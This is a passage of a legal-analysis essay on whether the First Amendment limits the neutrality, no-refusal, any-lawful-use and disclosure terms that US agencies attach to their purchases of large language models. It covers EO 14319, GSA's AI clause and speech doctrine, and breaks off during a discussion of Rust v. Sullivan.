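# Constitutional limits on the conditions the US government sets for the behaviour of AI models it buys

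## What the US government asks of the AI models it buys

US federal agencies buy access to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Since July 2025 the executive branch has attached terms to those purchases that cover what a model may say on political subjects, whether it may decline a request, what the government may use it for, and what its developer must disclose about it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, so these terms raise the constitutional question of how much control over a supplier's speech the government can gain by being its customer.

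Buyers specify what they want, and an agency that orders a translation can insist on accuracy without wronging the translator. Buying an LLM is less straightforward because the model produces text, often on contested subjects, and the developer usually sells much the same model to other customers.

### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its training, its system prompt, any filters and the developer's usage policy. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first using a vast body of text and then using selected examples and ratings that shape its tone, its judgments and the requests it declines. The system prompt is a standing set of plain-language instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Filters, which are usually separate programs, screen prompts and outputs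 and block some of them. The usage policy is a contractual list of things customers may not do with the model, and developers commonly train and filter their models to match it. A developer can rewrite the system prompt for a single customer in minutes, but changing the weights requires new training and produces a different model, which the developer must either give to all its customers or maintain separately for one. How difficult a government term is to meet therefore depends partly on which of these the developer has to change.

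### The executive order and the budget office's memo

The first federal instrument is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies and does not bind private companies, so this one works through purchasing. Agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two "Unbiased AI Principles".

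The truth-seeking principle requires an LLM to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The ideological neutrality principle requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". The only example given is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A contract term that holds a model to these principles is a *neutrality condition*.

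The order defines DEI broadly. The definition covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model's outputs represent the races and sexes, and incorporating concepts such as "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism." Nearly any buyer would want distorted facts fixed, but people disagree about these concepts. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a model that explains one of them and a model that endorses it, so the standard may not be as neutral as its name suggests. The failures Trump cited as examples were cruder. According to the order, one model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and another would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups.

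Trump deliberately limited the order to government purchasing. According to the preamble, the government ought to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but as a buyer it has a duty to avoid models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The government will rely first on that sentence in any lawsuit, since it supports the argument that the order regulates nobody. A challenger would have to show that the terms extend beyond the purchase.

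The order also softens its requirements. It left the details to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and that guidance had to account for technical limitations, leave room for different approaches, avoid demands for model weights where practicable, and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. OMB also had to let companies satisfy the neutrality principle's demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Together with the exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user, this suggests that a developer may build in a viewpoint if it is open about it, which would make the neutrality condition close to a labelling rule. Not all of the clauses that agencies later wrote kept the disclosure option.

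Each new contract for an LLM must require compliance with the principles. It must also make the contractor pay to decommission the model if the agency allows a reasonable period to fix noncompliance and then terminates the contract because of it. The contractor may be the model's developer or a vendor, such as a reseller or software integrator, that offers someone else's model.

OMB's guidance came on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo with the official number M-26-04, set no score or threshold for neutrality. Russell Vought, OMB's director, told agencies to collect documents instead, enough of them to judge whether a model complies. Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

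- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of how it trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests;
- guides for users;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask for more where it sees a need, for instance when the public will use a chatbot. Vought's longer list includes the system prompt, in particular any instructions for questions "subject to individual interpretation", and the types of output that filters restrict. It also includes the results of bias tests such as prompt pairs, in which a tester asks the model matched questions on political topics and compares the answers. Agencies may also ask about any change a company made to comply with regulation from a government other than the federal one, which, as worded, includes the American states as well as foreign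 governments. A contract term that requires a developer to hand over documents about its model is a *disclosure condition*.

In the memo, Vought told agencies to mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default when a contractor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and should add the terms to existing contracts before extending them, if not sooner. The requirements do not cover national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to apply them there "to the extent practicable". The contract terms also do not apply to models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, but the agency must still check those models against the principles. The executive order has no expiry date, but the memo lapses in December 2027, two years after its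 date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### The any-lawful-use term and the GSA clause

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected instead to developers' usage policies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the department's AI contracts to include an *any-lawful-use term*, which lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The term soon led to a dispute with the developer Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began with the Pentagon's ultimatum that the company permit "all lawful purposes", and it was followed by an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

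Within weeks, a civilian agency proposed the same idea. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs standing contracts that other agencies buy from, the largest being the Multiple Award Schedule, so a clause in its contracts affects purchases by many agencies. On 6 March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also included a requirement that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". A term that forbids a model to decline government requests because of the developer's own policies is a *no-refusal condition*.

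GSA added that the sentence should not be read to require retraining or a change to the weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) therefore took the sentence to affect filters and other guardrails "at the inference level", meaning those that operate while the model runs. But developers put many refusals into the weights during training. A model with such refusals would break the rule each time it declined a request, yet the contractor would have no duty to retrain it. The draft did not resolve this conflict, but it probably meant that the contractor would have had to switch off filters and rewrite system prompts, and could have left the trained-in refusals alone.

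The March neutrality condition copied the two principles, including the DEI example, and required "commercial efforts" to meet them. It was stricter than the executive order in one respect, because GSA left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. Disclosing a slant would therefore not have brought a developer into compliance. The government could also have run its own automated tests at any time, for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" among other things, without having to reveal the tests. The disclosure condition covered existing commercial documentation, including system cards and descriptions of known biases and of the contractor's methods for testing neutrality, under confidentiality protections. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms in a developer's commercial agreements, including its usage policy.

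Contractors objected, and on 17 June GSA published a rewritten clause for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), three lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block, compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and found that GSA had removed both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the no-refusal sentence. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order.

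According to Pullin and colleagues, neutrality was the one area where the June version was stricter. It dropped the words "commercial efforts" and required contractors to "ensure" compliance. GSA removed the reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general. It also listed ways such content might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and system prompts. Because the list included training data, the condition plainly applied to the underlying model that a developer's other customers also use. GSA made a small concession on testing, under which it would have had to disclose its benchmarks if it took action against a contractor over biased AI.

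GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, a company whose software platform offers other developers' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA had no authority to issue a government-wide one. Palantir also called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's "probabilistic AI system" does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal contractors, made the same point about neutrality in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It said that companies that operate or integrate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" because they do not control it. The Business Software Alliance wanted the duty reduced to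 "commercially reasonable efforts", with responsibility shared between developers and government customers, but did not ask GSA to drop the principles. These objections are practical rather than constitutional, but they bear on the constitutional argument because a term that a vendor cannot satisfy by its own efforts puts pressure on the developer behind it.

GSA gave way on much of this. At the end of September it issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that needs no formal rulemaking first. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers (the officials who sign for the government) could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases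 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through the model.

The final text drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Will quotes the replacement, which requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that, when users want facts or analysis, it prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledges uncertainty. This requirement keeps the truth-seeking principle in a weaker form and almost none of the neutrality principle. What remains of the neutrality principle is in the enforcement terms. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content",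 and it may now suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

Reactions to the changes were favourable but cautious. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase about ideological content could be code for the government deciding that certain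 content is "ideological" and refusing to work with companies whose models produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final form a better balance, with less room for "political weaponization", but could still imagine an official using it to coerce a company. McSherry's worry seems the more serious. A court could apply a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, which is familiar in contracts, but a power to test for undefined ideological content and then suspend use would leave the court very little to review.

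GSA deleted the no-refusal sentence in June, and Will's account of the final clause does not mention its return. The clause still takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes, but a usage policy that leads a model to decline a request no longer contradicts an express term. An agency that dislikes the refusals can stop using the model, as any customer could.

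### The Energy and Defense clauses

The neutrality condition remains in force despite GSA's retreat. Executive Order 14319 still requires every agency to include compliance with the principles in its LLM contracts, which is why Tillipman saw a limit to what GSA could do. Two large departments have also written their own contract language.

The fullest written version is a clause attached to the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May 2026. The clause applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. National security systems are exempt, and the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories are exempt for now. Under the clause, an AI system may not, in its default behaviour, "systematically favor or disfavor"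 a party, an ideology or a viewpoint. Its answers may take sides only when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. This wording does not mention DEI and is much more even-handed than the executive order's. It is also broader, because it covers every viewpoint, not only "dogmas", and makes no exception for a slant that the developer discloses.

The Department of Energy's clause requires the contractor to run documented tests for ideological bias on government-approved test suites, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to verify the system again each year. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must correct it at no charge, which may include "model or configuration adjustments". The clause does not rule out compulsory retraining, as GSA's March draft expressly did for its no-refusal sentence. On request, the contractor must also describe the system prompts and safety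 policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. If the contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The clause must also be passed on to subcontractors at every tier, so it can apply to a developer that has no contract with the department.

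The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, had sent acquisition leaders templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, standard language for solicitations, and contract language to enforce the principles. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department tailor the wording to the risk of the purchase. The neutrality condition therefore has no single wording. A challenger would have to choose which version to attack, and some are much easier to defend than others.

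### Four kinds of condition

The terms in these documents sort into four kinds.

| Condition | What the contract requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The model meets the Unbiased AI Principles | Executive Order 14319, Vought's memo, the Department of Energy clause, the Pentagon templates; a remnant in GSA's final clause |
| No-refusal | The model does not decline government requests because of the developer's own policies | The March 2026 GSA draft; GSA deleted it in June |
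| Any-lawful-use | The government may use the model for every lawful purpose, whatever the usage policy provides | The January 2026 Defense memo and the March 2026 GSA draft; GSA deleted it in June |
| Disclosure | The developer hands over documents about the model | Vought's memo, all three versions of the GSA clause, the Department of Energy clause, the Pentagon templates |

The boundaries are not sharp, because an any-lawful-use term can become a no-refusal condition. On its face, the term governs the customer's conduct, since the developer gives up the right to sue or cut off service over a use that its policy forbids. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse that use, permission alone will not be enough, and the government will next demand that the model comply. That demand concerns what the model produces.

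### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. A developer may give its model any political slant or have it refuse to discuss elections, and a user who objects has no constitutional claim against the company. But when an agency writes a contract clause, the Constitution applies because the clause is an act of the government.

*Viewpoint discrimination* means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. A city discriminates in this way if it bans only those lamp-post posters that criticise the mayor, but not if it bans all of them. Courts regard viewpoint discrimination as the gravest kind of speech restriction, and they almost always strike it down when the government regulates private speakers. *Strict scrutiny* is the hardest constitutional test, and few rules pass it. The government must show that a rule serves a compelling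 interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than the interest requires.

Whether a court applies strict scrutiny to a purchasing term depends on how it classifies the term, and first on whether a model's output is protected speech and, if so, whose. If the output counts as *government speech*, meaning the government's own expression, the government may choose its viewpoint freely and strict scrutiny does not apply. Under the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, however, the government may not offer a benefit or a contract on terms that make the recipient give up a constitutional right the government could not take away directly. A developer might also object to *compelled speech*, arguing that the government is making it produce or carry expression against its will. A company that loses federal business after criticising the government or publicly refusing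 its terms may bring a *retaliation claim*, which depends on whether officials took adverse action against it because of protected speech.

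## Whether a model's output is protected speech, and whose speech it is

A developer can challenge a contract term under the First Amendment only if the term burdens someone's speech. Unlike a newspaper article, an LLM's answer has no obvious speaker. It could be the speech of the developer that trained the model, the user who typed the prompt, the agency that put the model on its website, or nobody. The model itself isn't a serious candidate under present law. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that the Constitution doesn't give First Amendment rights to foreigners abroad, who make up most of humanity, and that an appeals court has refused those rights to a talking cat.

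### The case for each speaker

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues in three steps that a model's output is indirectly the speech of the company that developed it. Corporations have speech rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). A developer shapes what its model produces by choosing training sources and using human feedback, much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. And the law should not treat the developer worse for doing with data and algorithms what the publisher does by hiring reporters.

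Volokh and his two co-authors are not very confident in this argument. Companies do many things that affect what they say, including hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment can't protect all of them. A developer's staff also haven't written, or even seen, most of what its model produces. The three conclude that the question is hard and suggest that courts may never need to answer it, because users have rights of their own.

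Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the argument fails because influencing words is different from communicating through them. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because their designers use them to communicate ideas. According to Salib, an LLM's developer isn't trying to communicate anything in particular. It wants a system that can produce text on any subject, so nearly all the output concerns matters its engineers have never considered, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. A game has gone wrong if it contradicts its designer's message, but a model can name Paul as its favourite Beatle when all its engineers prefer George and still be working as intended. Salib thinks the developer being a company doesn't change this, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind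 it, and none of them is speaking through the model.

The user has a better claim to some outputs than to others. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, regards the model as the user's instrument. Salib replies with the example of Amber asking Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine. The poem is Betty's speech, and becomes Amber's only if Amber adopts it, for instance by chanting it in the street. That seems right for ordinary questions and answers, but less convincing for drafting, where the user already has a point to make and wants help making it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats such output as the user's own speech, amplified. Volokh and his co-authors reach a similar result by calling the model a tool. Appeals courts protect people who film the police because the recording contributes to later speech, and a model's output can contribute to an article in the same way.

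An agency can also adopt a model's output as its own speech. A benefits office does this when it publishes a model's answer as official guidance, but an analyst who reads an answer and deletes it does not. The separate tests for government speech determine whether putting a chatbot on a government website counts as adoption.

If all these claims fail, the output is nobody's speech. Salib takes that view of most output at the moment the model generates it. Others reach the same conclusion through an argument that Columbia Journalism Review describes as "speech certainty". Under this test, words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it, and nobody knows in advance what an LLM will produce. The test looks too strict, since it would also exclude a composer who leaves some of the notes to chance.

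### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the First Amendment protects LLM output. Its nearest decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment therefore protects those choices.

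The Court did not strike down either law. NetChoice, a trade association, had brought *facial challenges*, which attack a rule as written rather than a particular application of it. To decide such a challenge, a court has to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against the rest. The lower courts had not done so, and the Court sent the cases back. Kagan noted that curating a feed and transmitting direct messages might involve different levels of editorial choice, so the answer could differ by function. A challenge to a whole procurement clause would face the same difficulty, because one clause may cover a public chatbot, a coding tool and a program that sorts invoices.

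A developer can argue by analogy to *Moody*, comparing its usage policy to a platform's community standards and a model's refusal to a removed post. The analogy is imperfect because a platform selects from posts that other people wrote, while an LLM generates new text. How much *Moody* protects is also disputed. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, finds majority support only for the proposition that removing or demoting content is expressive when it enforces the platform's own content rules. Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms don't enforce such rules, and Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* observes that most decisions about what a feed displays don't enforce them.

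Illinois used this gap to get past TikTok's First Amendment defence, Harvard JOLT reports, by alleging that TikTok's recommendation algorithm maximises engagement without regard to subject matter. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose went further, and Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting the decision to block content but not the decision to recommend it. If courts applied that distinction to LLMs, refusals would be the best-protected part of a developer's design, and a no-refusal condition would be more open to challenge than a neutrality condition.

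Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full and added a concurrence that directly addresses LLMs. In her first example, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate, and they build an algorithm to delete them. The algorithm only carries out a human choice, so the First Amendment protects the deletions even if no person reviews them. In her second, the platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove "hateful" content, and an LLM determines what is hateful. Barrett asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

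Barrett's doubts matter because a developer probably needs her vote. She was one of only five justices who joined the majority in full, as Eugene Volokh noted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, wrote that editing and compiling aren't always expressive, since they don't always convey a message.

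### Written values and trained behaviour

Some developers now publish the values they train for, which ought to help them with Barrett's question. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a text it calls a constitution. One of its founders, in testimony quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), described its contents as "a set of normative principles", such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

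Volokh and colleagues anticipated the argument from such documents. They wrote that when a small group carefully crafts a model's output to reflect its own views, the model "may well be a conduit" for that group's ideas, and they gave an early paper on Anthropic's constitutional method as one example. Salib thinks values are too general to count as a message. A Buddhist developer might succeed in giving its model Buddhist values, but the model would still produce text on subjects about which Buddhism has no position, such as the weather and the history of the Yucatán. He compares training to bringing up a child. If a mother who strongly dislikes Aunt Jennifer teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody takes this as the mother's statement.

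The documents show that people made a choice, which meets part of Barrett's worry, but they don't show that every output carries the developer's message. A principle such as respect for political freedom leaves the model to work out what the principle requires in each conversation, which is close to Barrett's example of the "hateful" posts. A rule against endorsing candidates leaves very little to work out, so it resembles her protected algorithm. Because the specificity of the written rule is what matters, a long document of broad principles may help a developer less than a single sentence on the point in dispute.

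The Model Spec also directs a model to serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI fixes, and ordinarily to treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value. A government lawyer would quote this against OpenAI, because describing the model this way gives users a stronger claim to its output than OpenAI has, except where OpenAI's fixed limits apply.

Salib leaves room for a middle position by distinguishing the act of influencing a model from the resulting outputs. He accepts that the act might be expressive. When people rate sample answers in training, a rating may communicate the rater's opinion of an idea. He is inclined, though he doesn't defend this at length, to compare the rater to a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe. The comparison suits ratings of arithmetic but fits ratings of moral and political answers poorly, because there the rater's standard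 is itself an opinion about what ought to be said.

The most defensible conclusion is that a developer's written values make its training choices expressive, but don't make most of the model's individual sentences the developer's speech. That may be enough for a developer to challenge a purchasing term, because GSA's final clause and the Department of Energy's can both directly govern how a developer builds or configures its model. Salib is concerned with a different kind of rule. He wants to defend safety laws that forbid dangerous outputs, such as the formula for a new chemical weapon, and fears that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike them down. Unlike a law of that kind, a neutrality condition can't avoid regulating the developer's opinions, because its purpose is to govern which opinions the developer builds into the model.

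### A model that declines to take sides on abortion

Suppose a developer adopts a written rule that its model should explain the main positions on abortion and decline to say which is right. Staff write sample conversations, give low ratings to answers that take a side, and train the model until it reliably abstains. When a user then asks whether abortion is wrong, the model explains the arguments about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's control of her own body, and declines to choose between them.

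The developer has expressed the view that a widely used system shouldn't push people towards either side on abortion, though it has expressed no view on abortion itself. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about the organisers of a Boston parade, the Supreme Court protected the choice "not to propound a particular point of view", a phrase Barrett used in her question about AI. There is a good case that the abstention is the developer's own expression, since people at the company chose that specific result. The case is much weaker for the surrounding sentences, because nobody at the company wrote the summary of the arguments, and if the summary is wrong the developer will call it an error, not its position. The user has only asked a question, but if she pastes the answer into a speech to her local council, the words become hers.

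An order's effect depends on its wording. An order that the model must condemn abortion, or defend it, would replace the developer's choice with the government's, and the developer would have to rewrite its rule and probably retrain the model. It is a separate question whether that would be compelled speech of the kind a wedding-website designer successfully challenged in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). An order to state each state's legal time limit for abortion correctly would dictate only factual statements and leave the model's abstention in place.

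This developer's decision to train its model to abstain could satisfy the neutrality condition and violate the no-refusal condition. The model already meets the Department of Energy's requirement that a system not favour a viewpoint by default, so the developer would not have to change it. A competitor that had trained its model to defend abortion rights would have to give that up to win the same contract. Under GSA's March draft, however, if an agency had asked for a brief arguing one side and the model had declined under the developer's rule, the contractor would have breached the no-refusal sentence.

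### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and the cases since

The best-known ruling on LLM output leaves the question undecided. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who, she alleged, had been talking moments before his death to a chatbot on Character A.I., an app whose users converse with invented characters. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing the characters to those in video games. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether the case can go on. Senior Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida denied the motion on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She did dismiss one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress,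 because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

Conway ruled that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Courthouse News overstated this when it reported that she had said LLMs "are not speech". She objected that the companies had listed other media that the First Amendment protects without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she left open whether a fuller case would persuade her. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties settled in January 2026 before anyone made the fuller case. The ruling binds no other court, and FIRE, a free-speech group, considers its First Amendment analysis cursory.

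If another judge does take evidence, Mwafulirwa (2026) suggests in *A Free Speech Dilemma* examining how much of the training data came from humans, whether the system acts independently of human instruction, and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to humans. That may be right, but a developer's claim requires the developer to be the speaker, and a link to humans in general doesn't establish which human is speaking.

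Later cases have produced orders but have not settled the question. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against tools that generate realistic nude images of identifiable people. In September 2026 a district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons. Appeals courts usually look for some prospect of success before granting such relief, so the order is mildly encouraging for developers, but it contains no reasoning for other courts to follow.

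xAI's suit against Colorado is more relevant to purchasing. In it, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports, the company calls developing a model an "expressive act" and objects that the state's AI law would force it to alter training data and system prompts to suit the state's views on fairness and race. A developer could make nearly the same complaint about the neutrality condition. The judge paused enforcement on 27 April 2026, but only until after a decision on xAI's motion for an injunction, so the pause did not settle the constitutional claim. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow was still disputing the defence in October.

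### Listeners' rights

Conway did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, as it wanted. This seems at odds with her refusal to call the output speech, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, finds the whole First Amendment discussion weird. Her two positions are compatible, however, if people have a right to receive information even when no one with constitutional rights is speaking.

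Volokh and his co-authors consider listeners' rights the strongest argument for protecting AI output, because the First Amendment protects "speech" and not only speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailing foreign communist propaganda into the United States, relying on the rights of the Americans who would receive the mail, not those of the foreign government that sent it. Aristotle has no constitutional rights either, yet a ban on reading him would be plainly unconstitutional. On the same reasoning, a state could not forbid AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, because its citizens would lose arguments they might want to weigh. The lawyers on a Capitol Hill panel recorded in September 2026 also put users first (NetCaucus, 2026). Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, whose members include large technology companies,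 said he was deliberately listing developers' rights third, after the right to receive information and the right to use tools for speech.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* objects that a falling tree doesn't become a speaker because someone hears it. That is true, but unlike the sound of a falling tree, a model's answer about abortion law contains claims that a reader can believe, doubt or repeat. The reader's interest in those claims doesn't depend on who composed them.

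Salib raises a more serious objection. He agrees that listeners have rights in AI output but argues that those rights are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged the academics' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal, requiring little more than a legitimate and genuine reason. Sunstein attributes the ruling to the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), where the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation over his publications. That case also concerned immigration, but the organiser had speech rights of his own because he was already in the country.

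The comparison shows that a speaker's rights make a large difference. It doesn't show that immigration was irrelevant in *Mandel*, and *Lamont* suggests that it was relevant. The listeners won in *Lamont* even though the Court wasn't willing to rely on any rights of the sender, and no one in that case was trying to cross the border. Even on Salib's account, the government's power would have limits. He cites *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), a case about a school board that removed books from its libraries, to argue that officials may restrict what people receive based on viewpoint so long as their reasons aren't "narrowly partisan or political". An executive order that names DEI as its only example of dogma is open to the accusation that its reasons are just that.

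Listeners' rights are harder to invoke against purchasing terms than against laws. When a federal employee uses a model at work, the listener is the government, which has no First Amendment right to assert against itself. A member of the public who uses an agency's chatbot has such rights, but can usually ask a commercial version of the model the same question. The listeners' rights argument is strong when a contract term leads the developer to change the model it sells to everyone, because private users then lose output that the government could not have banned outright.

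## Government speech: when an agency's AI model speaks for the agency

A developer's objections to a neutrality condition mostly fail if the model's answers are the agency's own words, because the government may take sides when it speaks for itself. A health department may urge parents to vaccinate their children without presenting the case against vaccines, and an administration that dislikes diversity programmes may argue against them in its own publications.

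The usual justification for letting the government choose its own message appears in *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), a Supreme Court decision about licence plates. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a city couldn't run a recycling campaign if each letter to householders had to include "a long plea from the local trash disposal enterprise" against recycling. Voters who object to the message can remove the officials behind it. Breyer also noted that other parts of the Constitution, such as the ban on establishing a religion, still apply to what the government says, and that the Free Speech Clause may apply if the government compels private people to deliver its message.

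Private people voluntarily deliver much of the government's speech. Advertising agencies write its advertisements, sculptors carve its monuments, and clinics under contract pass on its messages to patients. Courts therefore need a way to tell a contractor who speaks for the government from a private speaker whom the government is trying to control.

### *Rust v. Sullivan* and the family-planning clinics

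The leading case on paid speakers is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). In 1970 Congress created Title X, a fund for family-planning services, and barred the money from going to programmes "where abortion is a method of family planning". For years the health department still let funded clinics discuss abortion with patients and refer them elsewhere for it. But in 1988 it issued regulations that prohibited funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them to an abortion provider, even if the patients asked. Projects also could not lobby for abortion or otherwise promote it, and they had to stay physically and financially separate from any abortion work by the same organisation.

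Staff had to give every pregnant patient a list of providers of prenatal care or social services. If she asked about abortion, they could reply that the project "does not consider abortion an appropriate method of family planning".

Clinics and doctors challenged the rules on their face, before the department had applied them to anyone. They argued that the rules were viewpoint discrimination because they banned neutral information about one lawful choice while requiring information that favoured the other. The Court ruled against them 5–4. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the government may favour childbirth over abortion and spend its money accordingly, and that funding one activity doesn't discriminate against the alternative. He pointed out that when Congress set up the National Endowment for Democracy to encourage democracy abroad, it didn't have to fund a rival programme for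 communism or fascism.

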